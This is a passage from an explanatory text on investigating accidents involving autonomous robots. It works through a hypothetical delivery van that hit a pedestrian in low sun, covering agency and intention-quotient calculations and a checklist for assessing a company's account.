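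The method requires the program, a trustworthy log and a question that can be stated in terms of the program's inputs. The van's rule receives a confidence score rather than the camera image of the woman in sunlight, so an investigator cannot use its formula to explain why the score was 0.35. The investigator could include the detector in the formula, but the calculation is much harder for a large network that processes camera images. Companies would also have to let others put questions to their software, and none of the four public accounts includes such an offer.

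### Testing for intention

After a serious accident, people may suspect that a robot was willing to cause harm to reach its goal. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes two measures, agency and an *intention quotient*, for examining such behaviour afterwards. The analysis uses a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of each resulting state.

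For each state s, the investigator calculates three probabilities of the harmful event: P_max if the agent did everything it could to cause the event, P_min if it did everything it could to avoid it, and P_π if it followed its actual policy. Then

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. The quotient rates the agent's behaviour from 0 (as effective as possible at avoiding the harm) to 1 (as effective as possible at causing it). High agency and a high quotient together are evidence of intention. If agency is low, the quotient means little, because the harm was almost equally likely whatever the agent did. When the accident alone is inconclusive, the investigator generates and analyses similar counterfactual scenarios, in which the agent may have had more control.

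Suppose a van 25 m away would hit the woman with probability 0.92 if it were trying to, and with probability 0.02 if it were trying to avoid her. Agency is the difference, 0.90. If the real van hits people in low sun with probability 0.88, its quotient is (0.88 − 0.02) / 0.90, or about 0.96. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that the van intended to hit a woman it had not detected.

The error comes from using a model in which the van has access to her location. Cano Córdoba analyses agents with perfect information separately from agents under uncertainty, and the distinction matters when a cue is missed. If the model gives the van only its percept, even the best policy can't brake specifically for her, so P_min rises and agency falls.

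Counterfactual scenarios can also expose the mistake. At midday, when the van detects people, it might hit her with probability 0.03, which gives a quotient of about 0.01. A van that was trying to hit people would still do so in better light. But the average quotient depends on the mix of scenarios. It is 0.48 with equal numbers of midday and low-sun scenarios, and 0.86 if nine out of ten are low-sun. An investigator should therefore report the results for each condition as well as the average.

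A low quotient would not clear the company, because even if it shows that the van was not aiming at the woman, the engineers may still have been careless about low sun. Logical queries have the same limit, since a proof that the van brakes whenever c reaches 0.6 does not show that 0.6 was a reasonable threshold. Neither method can establish from the van's records alone that the woman was there, and neither can provide the standard for judging whether the van should have detected her.

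### A checklist for readers

Suppose the van's company publishes this statement: "Low sun dazzled the camera. If the van had detected the pedestrian at 25 m, it would have stopped. The software worked as designed."

| Question to ask | Answer for the van |
|---|---|
| What does the account change, and what does it say would have followed? | It adds a detection at 25 m, and says the van would have stopped. The sentence about the sun is a separate claim about why there was no detection. |
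| Is the change to the world, the sensor reading, the percept, the decision rule or a person's behaviour? | The percept. The claim concerns the rule and the brakes, not the camera or the detector. |
| What shows that the cue was there, apart from the robot's own records? | A street camera. The statement should mention it. |
| Where did perception fail? | "Dazzled" suggests the camera alone, but the detector gave the woman a score of 0.35 and the threshold rejected it. The statement leaves out both numbers. |
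| How did the company work out the counterfactual, and when does it start? | It does not say. The claim is plausible, because the van needs less than 18 m to stop even on a slippery road. But the account starts with the van at 10 m/s and ignores whether it should have slowed in the glare. |
| What else would have prevented the harm? | A threshold of 0.3, a lidar or a lower speed. The company controlled all three. |
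| Which standard says the robot should have perceived the cue, and who set it? | "As designed" refers to the company's own standard. Readers should ask whether the specification covered low sun before the accident. |
| Who answers for meeting that standard? | The maker for the sensors and the threshold, the operator for sending the van out in low sun. Here one company may be both. |
| Who has the evidence, and who else can check it? | The company has the log. A regulator or an independent engineer would need the log and the software version to rerun the drive. |
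| Do other reports repeat the claim accurately? | "Investigators blame sun for van crash" would be wrong if the only source were this statement. |

Given these answers, a reader can provisionally accept that the van would have stopped after a detection at 25 m, but not that the sun alone explains the missed detection or that the company is blameless because the van "worked as designed".
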